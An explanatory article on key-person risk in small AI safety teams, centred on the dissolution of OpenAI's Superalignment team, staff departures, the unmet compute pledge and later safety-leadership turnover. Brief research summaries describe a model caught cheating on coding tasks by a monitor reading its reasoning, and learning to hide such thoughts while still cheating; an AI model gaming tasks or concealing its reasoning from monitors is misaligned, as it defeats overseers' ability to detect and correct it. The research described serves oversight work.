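# Key-person risk and succession in small AI safety teams

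## What is key-person risk, and why are AI safety teams exposed to it?

Key-person risk is the danger that an organisation loses the ability to do something it needs because one person, or a very small number of people, leave. The term comes from business and finance, where firms insure themselves against the risk and analysts warn shareholders about it. FM magazine's *How to manage key-person risk* (2019) reports that in 2014 the London firm BlueBay Asset Management closed a $1.4 billion hedge fund after the fund's senior portfolio manager announced that he was leaving to start his own venture. BlueBay, which managed $66 billion, carried on, but it had lost a capability that depended on one man.

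AI safety is the work of finding out whether advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and making that harm less likely. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems, mainly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The rest happens in government institutes, non-profits and university groups. Many of these teams are small, and some of their skills have existed for only a few years.

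A key person is someone whose departure would stop or badly weaken a task that the organisation needs. Rank is a poor guide to who these people are. In an interview with FM magazine, the management consultant Bruce Epstein described them as the formal or informal "go-to" colleagues whom others rely on every day, and who may be neither managers nor designated experts. In an AI company, a key person could be the only engineer who knows why a certain test for dangerous behaviour keeps giving false alarms.

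Dana Minbaeva, a professor of human resource management at Copenhagen Business School, argued in the same article that firms should worry about strategic positions rather than individual people, since positions outlast the people who hold them. She means positions that bear directly on strategy, where the quality of the work depends heavily on who holds the job, and that need company-specific and tacit knowledge rarely found on the outside labour market. Her advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a position that needs knowledge the market cannot supply stays empty in practice until someone inside has learned the job.

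Succession is the replacement of a person in a role, including the transfer of knowledge, authority and contacts. A company can therefore name a new head of safety on the day the old one leaves and still need another year to complete the succession.

Key-person risk in a safety team threatens the organisation's oversight capacity, meaning its ability to detect that an AI system is unsafe, judge how serious the problem is, and get the finding acted on. The organisation loses this capacity if any one of these steps fails. For example, automated tests may still flag odd behaviour after someone leaves, but the capacity is gone if nobody left on the team can tell a real warning from a quirk of the test.

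### What leaves with a person

Know-how is the ability to do the work, which includes running the tests, building the tools and remembering what failed last time. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which a skilled person can use but cannot fully put into words. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and led its research on how models should respond to emotionally dependent users. She took that experience to Anthropic, as The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported.

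Judgment is the skill of deciding which results to trust, which problems matter and when a safety claim is not yet supported. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, one person was the main author of Anthropic's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for Claude. If that person left, Anthropic would still have the text but would need someone else to work out what it implies for a case nobody foresaw.

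Standing is the authority and internal influence that let a person win resources or delay a launch. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team got around 1–2%, according to New Yorker reporting that Tech Brew summarised. A successor can inherit such a pledge with the job title, but has to build the influence needed to get it fulfilled.

Outside contacts are people at other organizations who trust a particular employee, such as testers, officials, and researchers at other companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that some outside testers, including government testers in the United States and Britain, prefer not to make their full findings public (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). This suggests that if the employee who handled those testers left, published reports could not replace that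 employee's knowledge of the exchanges.

The distinction matters because the losses fall on different parties. When Vallone changed employers, OpenAI lost her know-how and judgment, but the field kept them. Standing is harder to transfer, because a respected researcher arrives at a new company with a reputation but no record of winning arguments there. The old company's management also has one fewer person whose objections it would find hard to ignore.

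### How many people there are

There is no official register of AI safety workers. One detailed public tally, from September 2025, came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. (Two half-time workers make one FTE.) The same compiler's estimate for 2022 was 400. He used an AI search tool to find the organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. Technical work in his list includes alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and verifying that they do), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations of dangerous behaviour and some AI security.

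Readers thought the tally was too low in some places and too high in others. A researcher at a Berkeley centre listed with 10 people put the real figure at about 18. He pointed out that the method counts only staff at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, so it misses people who do the same work under another label. He added that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. Someone at a British institute listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The total of 1,100 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

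Key-person risk depends more on how these people are spread across groups than on how many there are. More than half of the technical groups on the list have an estimated five people or fewer, and several entries are a single person. Chain-of-thought monitoring means checking the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs of misbehaviour, and the only group listed under it had four people.

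Counts of safety staff at the big laboratories disagree even more. The September 2025 tally gave Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Six months later, a count by Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, used a wider definition and found far more. Olson (2026) reported it in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March, after the laboratories declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the column as Mint reprinted it. Anthropic had 119 of them.

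The firm counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. It also included people working to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, which is safety work but takes different skills from checking whether a model deceives its testers. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't list the job. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and again gave no figures of their own. The only source for the split between the other three companies is second-hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave roughly 50 at Google DeepMind.

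AI companies have disclosed little when asked directly about the size of their safety teams. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked them to count each technical employee once, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" in a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). A year earlier, the same company, then called Zhipu AI, treated the figure as confidential, while xAI reported three people in one safety team and one in another (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI gave no number in either year.

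In 2026 OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment. The list was soon out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and in July Gizmodo reported that Heidecke was leaving. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry on the OECD's AI site, records that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, the first name on the list, in August.

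### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose k people share a skill and each independently has a probability h of leaving within a year. The chance that all of them leave that year is h^k. If h is 25%, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not a measured leaving rate, the chance of losing the skill is 25% with one holder, 6.3% with two, and 1.6% with three.

On these assumptions, adding a second person is well worth it, and adding a third is still worthwhile, though less so. Software engineers reason similarly about a project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project unable to continue.

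The calculation can also include joint departures, in which several people leave together or for the same reason. If s is the probability that a joint departure includes all the holders within the year, and the holders otherwise decide separately as before, the chance of losing the skill becomes s + (1 − s)h^k. The table sets s at 5%, again an invented figure.

| People who hold the skill (k) | Separate departures only | With a 5% chance of a joint departure |
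|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5.4% |

With three holders who might leave together, the risk of losing all of them is 6.5%, about the same as with two who leave independently (6.3%). Training more holders cannot bring the risk below s, the chance of a joint departure. Adding a fourth holder lowers the risk from 6.5% to 5.4%, while halving s instead lowers it to 4.0%. If s is anywhere near the value used here, a manager should care more about why people might leave together than about adding another holder.

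If ten people each hold one skill that nobody else on the team has, and h is again 25%, the same arithmetic gives a chance of about 94% that the team loses at least one of those skills within the year, even without any joint departure.

The calculation leaves out hiring, so it overstates the risk. A team that replaces each leaver quickly will seldom go from three holders to none. Leaving out training time has the opposite effect, because a newcomer who needs a year to learn the skill does not count as a holder during that year. Training seems to be the harder problem in AI safety. Fellowship programmes expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, but experienced researchers who could mentor them are scarce, and hiring managers have responded by looking for recruits who need little supervision.

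The formula also leaves out partial loss. It counts a skill as intact while one holder remains, even if the two who left were better at it or the last holder has time only for urgent work. It also keeps h fixed for those who stay, although a departure that doubles a colleague's workload may well raise the odds that the colleague leaves next.

### Why departures come together

Many members of safety teams took the job because they hold similar beliefs about how dangerous advanced AI could be and how carefully a company should proceed. A single management decision, such as an early launch or a cut in computing time, can therefore give all of them the same reason to resign in the same month. It is more reasonable to assume that people decide separately whether to resign when they share little besides a skill.

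Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI researchers who cited governance concerns when they left, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* notes. The evidence about why people left OpenAI later is weaker. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that he suspected his departing colleagues shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) and unready for it. But he said he could not speak to everyone's reasoning, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

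Conviction can also keep people in place. Someone who thinks the work is vital may turn down a better-paid job that a less committed engineer would accept. In the formula, conviction then lowers h but raises s, which can make losing the skill more likely overall. If three committed holders each have a 15% chance of leaving independently and also face a 5% chance of leaving together, the team loses the skill with probability 5.3%. If three less committed holders each have a 25% chance of leaving and never leave as a group, that probability is 1.6%. In most years, though, the committed team would look more stable.

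A shared manager is another reason departures can be linked. In a small team, one person often does the hiring, argues for the budget and shields unpopular findings from the rest of the company. If that person leaves, the whole team loses that protection at once, and its members may follow them to a new employer. Vallone's new manager at Anthropic is Jan Leike, who headed safety research at OpenAI until May 2024. Rosie Campbell, another OpenAI safety researcher, cited a change in workplace culture since many pivotal staff had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Both women may have left for the same reasons as the people before them, so neither case proves that one exit caused another, though the effect on the remaining team is much the same either way.

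Reorganisation can increase key-person risk. When Heidecke left, OpenAI named an interim head of safety systems and put his teams under Glaese, who already ran alignment, Gizmodo reported, citing Wired. Of the two leaders OpenAI had named to the Future of Life Institute, only Glaese remained, and more people now depended on her staying.

A larger team can absorb some departures. Forty people will usually have several managers and differing opinions about the company, so a decision that drives some of them out leaves others at work. A team of four doesn't have that variety. Other kinds of AI research also depend on small groups. According to Mint, roughly a dozen people did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, in a workforce of about 4,000. But a protein structure stays solved after the researchers leave, whereas safety teams have to repeat their checks for each new AI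 model.

In reply to the Glass.ai count, Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" but ran through all its key teams. If so, its safety staff have different managers and work among colleagues with different views, so a walkout is less likely to take everyone who has a given skill than the headcount implies. Outsiders cannot check this because they would need to know how many people can do each task, and the answers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave to the Future of Life Institute name teams but do not give those numbers.

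## What was lost when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team?

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and broke it up in May 2024. The team worked on how people could keep a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, doing what they intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problem and said that success would include evidence good enough to convince other researchers.

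Sutskever and Leike started from a weakness in how companies train chatbots. Training pushes a model towards the answers that people rate highly, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. The two planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on a very large scale. Before trusting it, they wanted a training method for tasks that people struggle to judge, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. They would then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

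OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to superalignment, spread over four years. Leike told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the figure included chips on order as well as those in use, and that it might exceed all other spending on alignment combined. He said the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment." It then had about 20 people, and he doubted it would pass 100 within the four years, because most of the growth was supposed to come from machines.

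The pledge was loosely worded. It set no yearly schedule and committed compute to the problem rather than to the team, and OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute". But in July 2023, Leike said he was fairly optimistic that he could get more than the 20% if he found a good use for it.

### The weak-to-strong experiments

A group led by Collin Burns produced the team's best-known result. Leike had originally wanted to avoid relying on how models behave on tasks unlike the ones they trained on, because researchers understood that behaviour poorly. He changed his mind when the question became what researchers could do if they did understand it, which Sutskever had also been asking. Two experienced people decided that a problem most colleagues avoided was worth a team's time, which is an example of judgment in the sense used here.

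Nobody can yet run an experiment in which people supervise a superhuman AI, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

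Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large one would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 70% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered half the gap, whereas merely copying the small model would recover none of it.

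On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Training a series of intermediate-sized models, each on labels from the one before, improved the results.

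Results were poorest on the task closest to OpenAI's real work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The team also listed two ways the experiment was easier than the real problem. Its large models had already been trained on huge amounts of human writing, so they had some of the knowledge needed for correct, human-level answers to these tasks, while superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. Future models may also be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. The experiments were a proof of concept, and the team was scheduled to have three and a half more years to build on them.

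### From the board crisis to the dissolution

A month before the paper came out, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part, lost his board seat.

Sutskever never went back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. Kahn's sources denied reports that he was still co-leading the team remotely and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. Leike ran the team alone for the next six months.

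The Superalignment team was already losing people before OpenAI dissolved it. William Saunders left early in 2024. That spring OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two of the paper's authors. It had already moved Izmailov off the team, according to *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models*. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Aschenbrenner was reportedly dismissed for leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive.

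On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and within hours Leike posted "I resigned". Three days later Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That day Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them.

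Accounts of Sutskever's motives differ. In his farewell statement, he endorsed Altman, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely, and mentioned a personal project. This is weak evidence of what he thought, because a departing founder has reasons to be polite. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* summarised a press report that he had disagreed with Altman about the pace of development. Fortune (2025) repeated the reporter Karen Hao's account that in 2023 he did not want Altman to have "the finger on the button for AGI".

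According to the same summary, Sutskever's exit was the final straw for Leike, who had been struggling to get resources. If that is right, the two resignations were a joint departure in the strict sense, and the team lost both leaders in one day.

### Standing and the fight for chips

Kahn's sources all said that the team never received close to 20% of OpenAI's secured compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex", between budgets. The sources said that higher-ups routinely refused the team's flex requests, with Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivering the refusals and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, taking part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. His sources gave no exact share, though the New Yorker's later figure of 1–2% is consistent with their account.

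One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the promised 20% of compute. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team with 1% of the chips after ten months was still on schedule. OpenAI could also have counted alignment work in other groups, since it had pledged the compute to the problem of alignment rather than to the team. Without a set schedule, the team needed somebody who could win the argument for compute every quarter.

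According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to protect its access to compute. Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after the November crisis, as one would expect if his influence had been protecting the team. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

Until November, Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, and it is hard to imagine a safety researcher with more influence. If the dissenting account is right and the team was short of chips even then, his standing was never enough to get the pledge honoured, and losing it hurt the team less than the other sources believed. Both accounts could be partly true, if the allocation was poor from the beginning and got worse after November. The December paper doesn't help to choose between them, because its experiments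 adapted existing models, which takes far less compute than training new ones.

The five who agree are also weaker evidence than five independent witnesses, because they knew the same team and may have formed their view of events by talking to one another. A change after November could also have had causes other than Sutskever's absence, such as growing demand for chips from ChatGPT. The company's quarterly allocations for 2023 and 2024 would settle most of these questions, but OpenAI has not published them. On the available evidence, Sutskever's loss of influence probably made things worse, but he had probably never secured what OpenAI promised.

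Sutskever's standing collapsed in November 2023 when he voted against Altman and lost. The team had no advocate from then on, although he stayed on staff until May 2024, so anyone tracking resignations would have noticed the loss six months late. OpenAI named Jakub Pachocki chief scientist as soon as Sutskever left, but by the end of that week it had dissolved the team.

Leike's experience suggests that a colleague could inherit little of this standing. He had the title, the research record and sole charge of the team, but in his resignation posts he described months of "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute. Because the team's strategy was to turn compute into alignment, the shortage came close to defeating it even with every researcher still in place. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

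### How many people left

People kept leaving OpenAI through the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at the company, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so he was counting the summer's departures from outside, and his 30 included people from teams other than Superalignment. A company spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record to Goldman but did not offer a different count.

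Published names provide a rough check on the estimate. Goldman listed eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike: the co-founder John Schulman, three people who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper (Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu), Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and Jonathan Uesato. Adding the two leaders, Kokotajlo himself, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov gives 14 names, which matches the drop from 30 to 16. Nobody has published the list of 30, so the match may be partly luck, but it makes the estimate more believable.

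Kokotajlo did not think that people had organised their exits, and described them as "individually giving up". That still counts as a joint departure if they gave up for the same reason. If each of 30 people independently had a 25% chance of leaving within a year, the invented rate from the earlier calculation, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 0.8%. So either AGI safety staff at OpenAI were far more likely to leave than that, or something was driving them out together. The count alone isn't enough to tell which, but Leike's complaints and Kokotajlo's account of a "chilling effect" on publishing risk research point towards a common cause.

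Seven of the weak-to-strong paper's 12 authors had left by the end of August: Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Wu, Leike and Sutskever. They included the first three names on the paper and both heads of the team. Accounts of the exits do not mention the other five, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar. All five were among the ten primary authors, so OpenAI kept half of the people who had done most of the work. By the earlier calculation, several people at the company still had the skill, although the person who had led the project was gone.

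### Where the people and the research went

On 28 May 2024, two weeks after he resigned, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". According to *The Breaking Point* (2025), his new team would work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI), weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. All three had been central to his work at OpenAI.

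Burns and Kirchner also went to Anthropic. So did Schulman, who left OpenAI in August after being named scientific lead for its alignment work in May. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. Unlike Leike, he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months.

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. The founders said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only product. Sutskever could therefore still apply his judgment about which problems matter, but in a private company with no obligation to share what it learns. Aschenbrenner set up an investment firm, so alignment research lost his skills altogether.

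The Anthropic group has continued the weak-to-strong research. Burns and Leike co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), which starts from the same problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Its method uses no weak supervisor. Instead, it searches for a set of labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model itself, then trains the model on them. On tests of truthfulness and of checking mathematical answers, this matched training on correct labels. In 2026 Leike and Kirchner took part in Anthropic experiments in which copies of Claude did weak-to-strong research, a small version of the automated researcher that OpenAI had announced in 2023.

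Researchers who had never worked at OpenAI could take up the idea too. Burns and colleagues had released code and designed the experiment to work with any pair of models, so a university group could run it without the most expensive systems. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared in the same month as the dissolution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave mathematical limits on how well the student can do. Its main practical lessons are that the weak supervisor has to be reasonably good, and that too much training on its labels makes the student copy its errors, an effect Burns and colleagues had already observed.

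In July 2023 Leike told Filan that DeepMind and Anthropic were doing research related to the Superalignment team's work. He saw advantages in this, since laboratories tend to be sceptical of each other's results, but he also saw a risk of duplicated effort and a case for putting all alignment researchers in one place. The 2024 departures from OpenAI moved the field slightly in that direction by bringing more of these researchers together at Anthropic.

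Some of the team's research materials could not leave OpenAI. The poor result on ChatGPT preferences came from a private dataset, and the models in the experiments belonged to OpenAI. Leike's group could test the same idea on Claude, but it could not repeat that experiment or check whether a later OpenAI model did better.

| What the team had | Who could use it after August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Published design, results and code | Anyone with a weaker and a stronger model |
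| First-hand skill with the experiments | Anthropic, through Burns, Kirchner and Leike; OpenAI, through the authors who stayed |
| The GPT-4 family of models and the ChatGPT preference data | OpenAI |
| A named claim on 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | Nobody |

Most of the team's expertise moved elsewhere and some stayed at OpenAI, so the field as a whole lost little know-how, and Anthropic gained a lot. OpenAI fared worse, because an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a training method cannot make OpenAI delay a model. Some employees still at OpenAI could find such a flaw, but after May they no longer had a head of alignment with Leike's record or a chief scientist whose main research focus was alignment.

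### OpenAI's case for spreading the researchers out

OpenAI presented the dissolution as a reorganisation. It moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them "cloistered", as Holmes put it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post that The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called lengthy but vague. The post's clearest argument was for "a very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the models under development. Kahn read it as a shift from theories about future models to testing current ones.

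There is a good argument for this, and Leike had made a version of it himself. He told Filan that one reason to do alignment research inside OpenAI was to work closely with the other teams. If the methods were any good, they should help to align GPT-5, and that would test whether the team was on the right track. A separate team can spend years on problems that turn out not to matter.

Spreading people out should also make joint departures less likely, and it lets more colleagues learn their skills. People kept leaving in the first three months after the reorganisation, but many of them had probably decided to go before it.

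A dedicated team has a leader whose job is to ask for chips, and people can see when it doesn't get them, as with the compute pledge. Once its members are spread across a dozen groups, each of them competes for resources with the group's other projects, and nobody has to explain why the four-year goal is behind schedule. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. They could still use their skills, but whether the work continued now depended on the priorities of several managers.

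Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. OpenAI responded in part by announcing a Safety and Security Committee ten days after the dissolution. Altman sat on it with three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. The committee could not replace the team, since it reviewed procedures and did no research.

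The Safety and Security Committee was a weak check at first because Sam Altman, the chief executive, helped to judge his own company's safeguards. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined the board in August. OpenAI also gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. That is more formal authority over launches than Sutskever's team ever had, and it belongs to a post rather than a person. But the committee depends on company staff to find the problems that would justify a delay.

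OpenAI kept publishing safety research, and the first papers came out soon after it dissolved the team. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) described a method for breaking GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million separate patterns that researchers can try to interpret. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, June 2024) described a model trained to point out errors in code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) showed that training a strong model to convince a weaker checker made the strong model's solutions easier for people to check.

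These papers are poor evidence about the reorganisation because the work in them began before it. Leike co-wrote all three, and Sutskever and Wu co-wrote the first. A research group can keep up a good publication record for months after the people who did the work have left.

Later papers are a better test. In *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), Guan and colleagues trained models to reason through written safety rules before answering, a method for products already in use. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o could monitor a more capable reasoning model this way, so a weaker system was again overseeing a stronger one. They also found that training a model to keep bad thoughts out of its reasoning could teach it to hide them and keep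 cheating. Baker and Gao, two of the weak-to-strong authors who had stayed, worked on that study. Joglekar, a third, led *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), in which a model learns to write a separate, honest report on whether it followed its instructions.

That record supports OpenAI's claim that alignment research would continue without the team. It also shows how much the work now depended on a few of the people who had stayed. In February 2026, TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported the break-up of a later unit and quoted a job advertisement for an OpenAI group called Alignment. The advertisement sought people to develop methods that make AI follow human intent, including in adversarial situations. OpenAI was still recruiting for much the same problem, but it no longer promised a deadline or a fixed share of its chips, as it had in 2023.

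## How has OpenAI replaced its safety leaders since 2024?

After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI filled most of its senior safety posts quickly, usually from inside the company, but few of the people it chose stayed in those posts for long. Eight safety leaders, including Leike, have public start and end dates, and only two of them held their posts for more than a year.

The job of head of preparedness changed hands most often. The Preparedness team tests whether a new model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Preparedness Framework sets out what OpenAI should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the team first. OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist. His successor, Joaquin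 Quiñonero Candela, led the team until March 2025, when he gave up management to join a healthcare team as "an intern", as he put it on LinkedIn.

OpenAI did not replace Candela at first. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leadership rotates every year, handled all the governance. By December 2025 the company was again looking for a single head of preparedness. Fortune (2025) reported that it was offering $555,000 a year plus equity, and that Altman had warned applicants they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post had been vacant for about ten months.

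Succession went more smoothly in Safety Systems, whose work included preparedness tests and methods for training models to follow safety rules. Lilian Weng left in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021, took over. When he left in July 2026, OpenAI promoted Saachi Jain, who already led safety teams there, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Both already knew the work and their colleagues, which is probably why OpenAI could name them at once.

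The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports when Scandinaro's time as head of preparedness ended. The dates for two smaller functions come from Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and from CTech and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

| Post | Holder | Dates in post | Tenure | Successor and gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
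| Head of alignment, co-lead of Superalignment | Jan Leike | July 2023 – May 2024 | 10 months | John Schulman, the same month | Obsolete |
| Scientific lead for alignment | John Schulman | May – August 2024 | 3 months | Mia Glaese, by 2026; gap unclear | Obsolete, PYMNTS |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until November 2024 | Start date unclear | Johannes Heidecke, no reported gap | Obsolete, PYMNTS |
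| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | November 2024 – July 2026 | 20 months | Saachi Jain (interim), no gap | PYMNTS |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 – July 2024 | 7 months | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, no gap | Obsolete |
| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 – March 2025 | 8 months | Dylan Scandinaro, after 10 months | Obsolete, The Decoder |
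| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February – July 2026 | 5 months | Separate leads for each risk, under Jain | The Next Web |
| Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Start date unclear | None; team disbanded | Obsolete |
| Head of mission alignment | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 – February 2026 | 16 months | None; team disbanded | Platformer |
| Head of ethics | Chloé Bakalar | August 2025 – August 2026 | Just under 12 months | None reported | CTech, Tom's Guide |

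Leike's count starts with the launch of Superalignment, when he was already head of alignment. Mądry's count starts on the date Obsolete gives for when his team was created.

The median of the eight complete tenures is nine months. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, said he had overseen reports on 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The Indian Express. That averages one launch every three and a half months, though the true interval may be shorter because he may not have worked on the reports from his first day. At that rate, a typical safety leader was in post for two or three major launches, and the vacancy in preparedness lasted for about three. A new head who must first build the influence to delay a launch therefore has few chances to use it.

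The median probably understates how long these leaders stay in post, because it leaves out those still serving, as well as Weng and Brundage, whose start dates are missing. Four of the eight tenures ended with a move to another job inside OpenAI, so the company could still ask those people for advice. It did lose their standing in the post and whatever judgment their successors had to learn again.

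### The July 2026 merger of safety and research

In early July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. OpenAI had just put the safety teams under Glaese and made her vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganization in a memo seen by Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, and so faced "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

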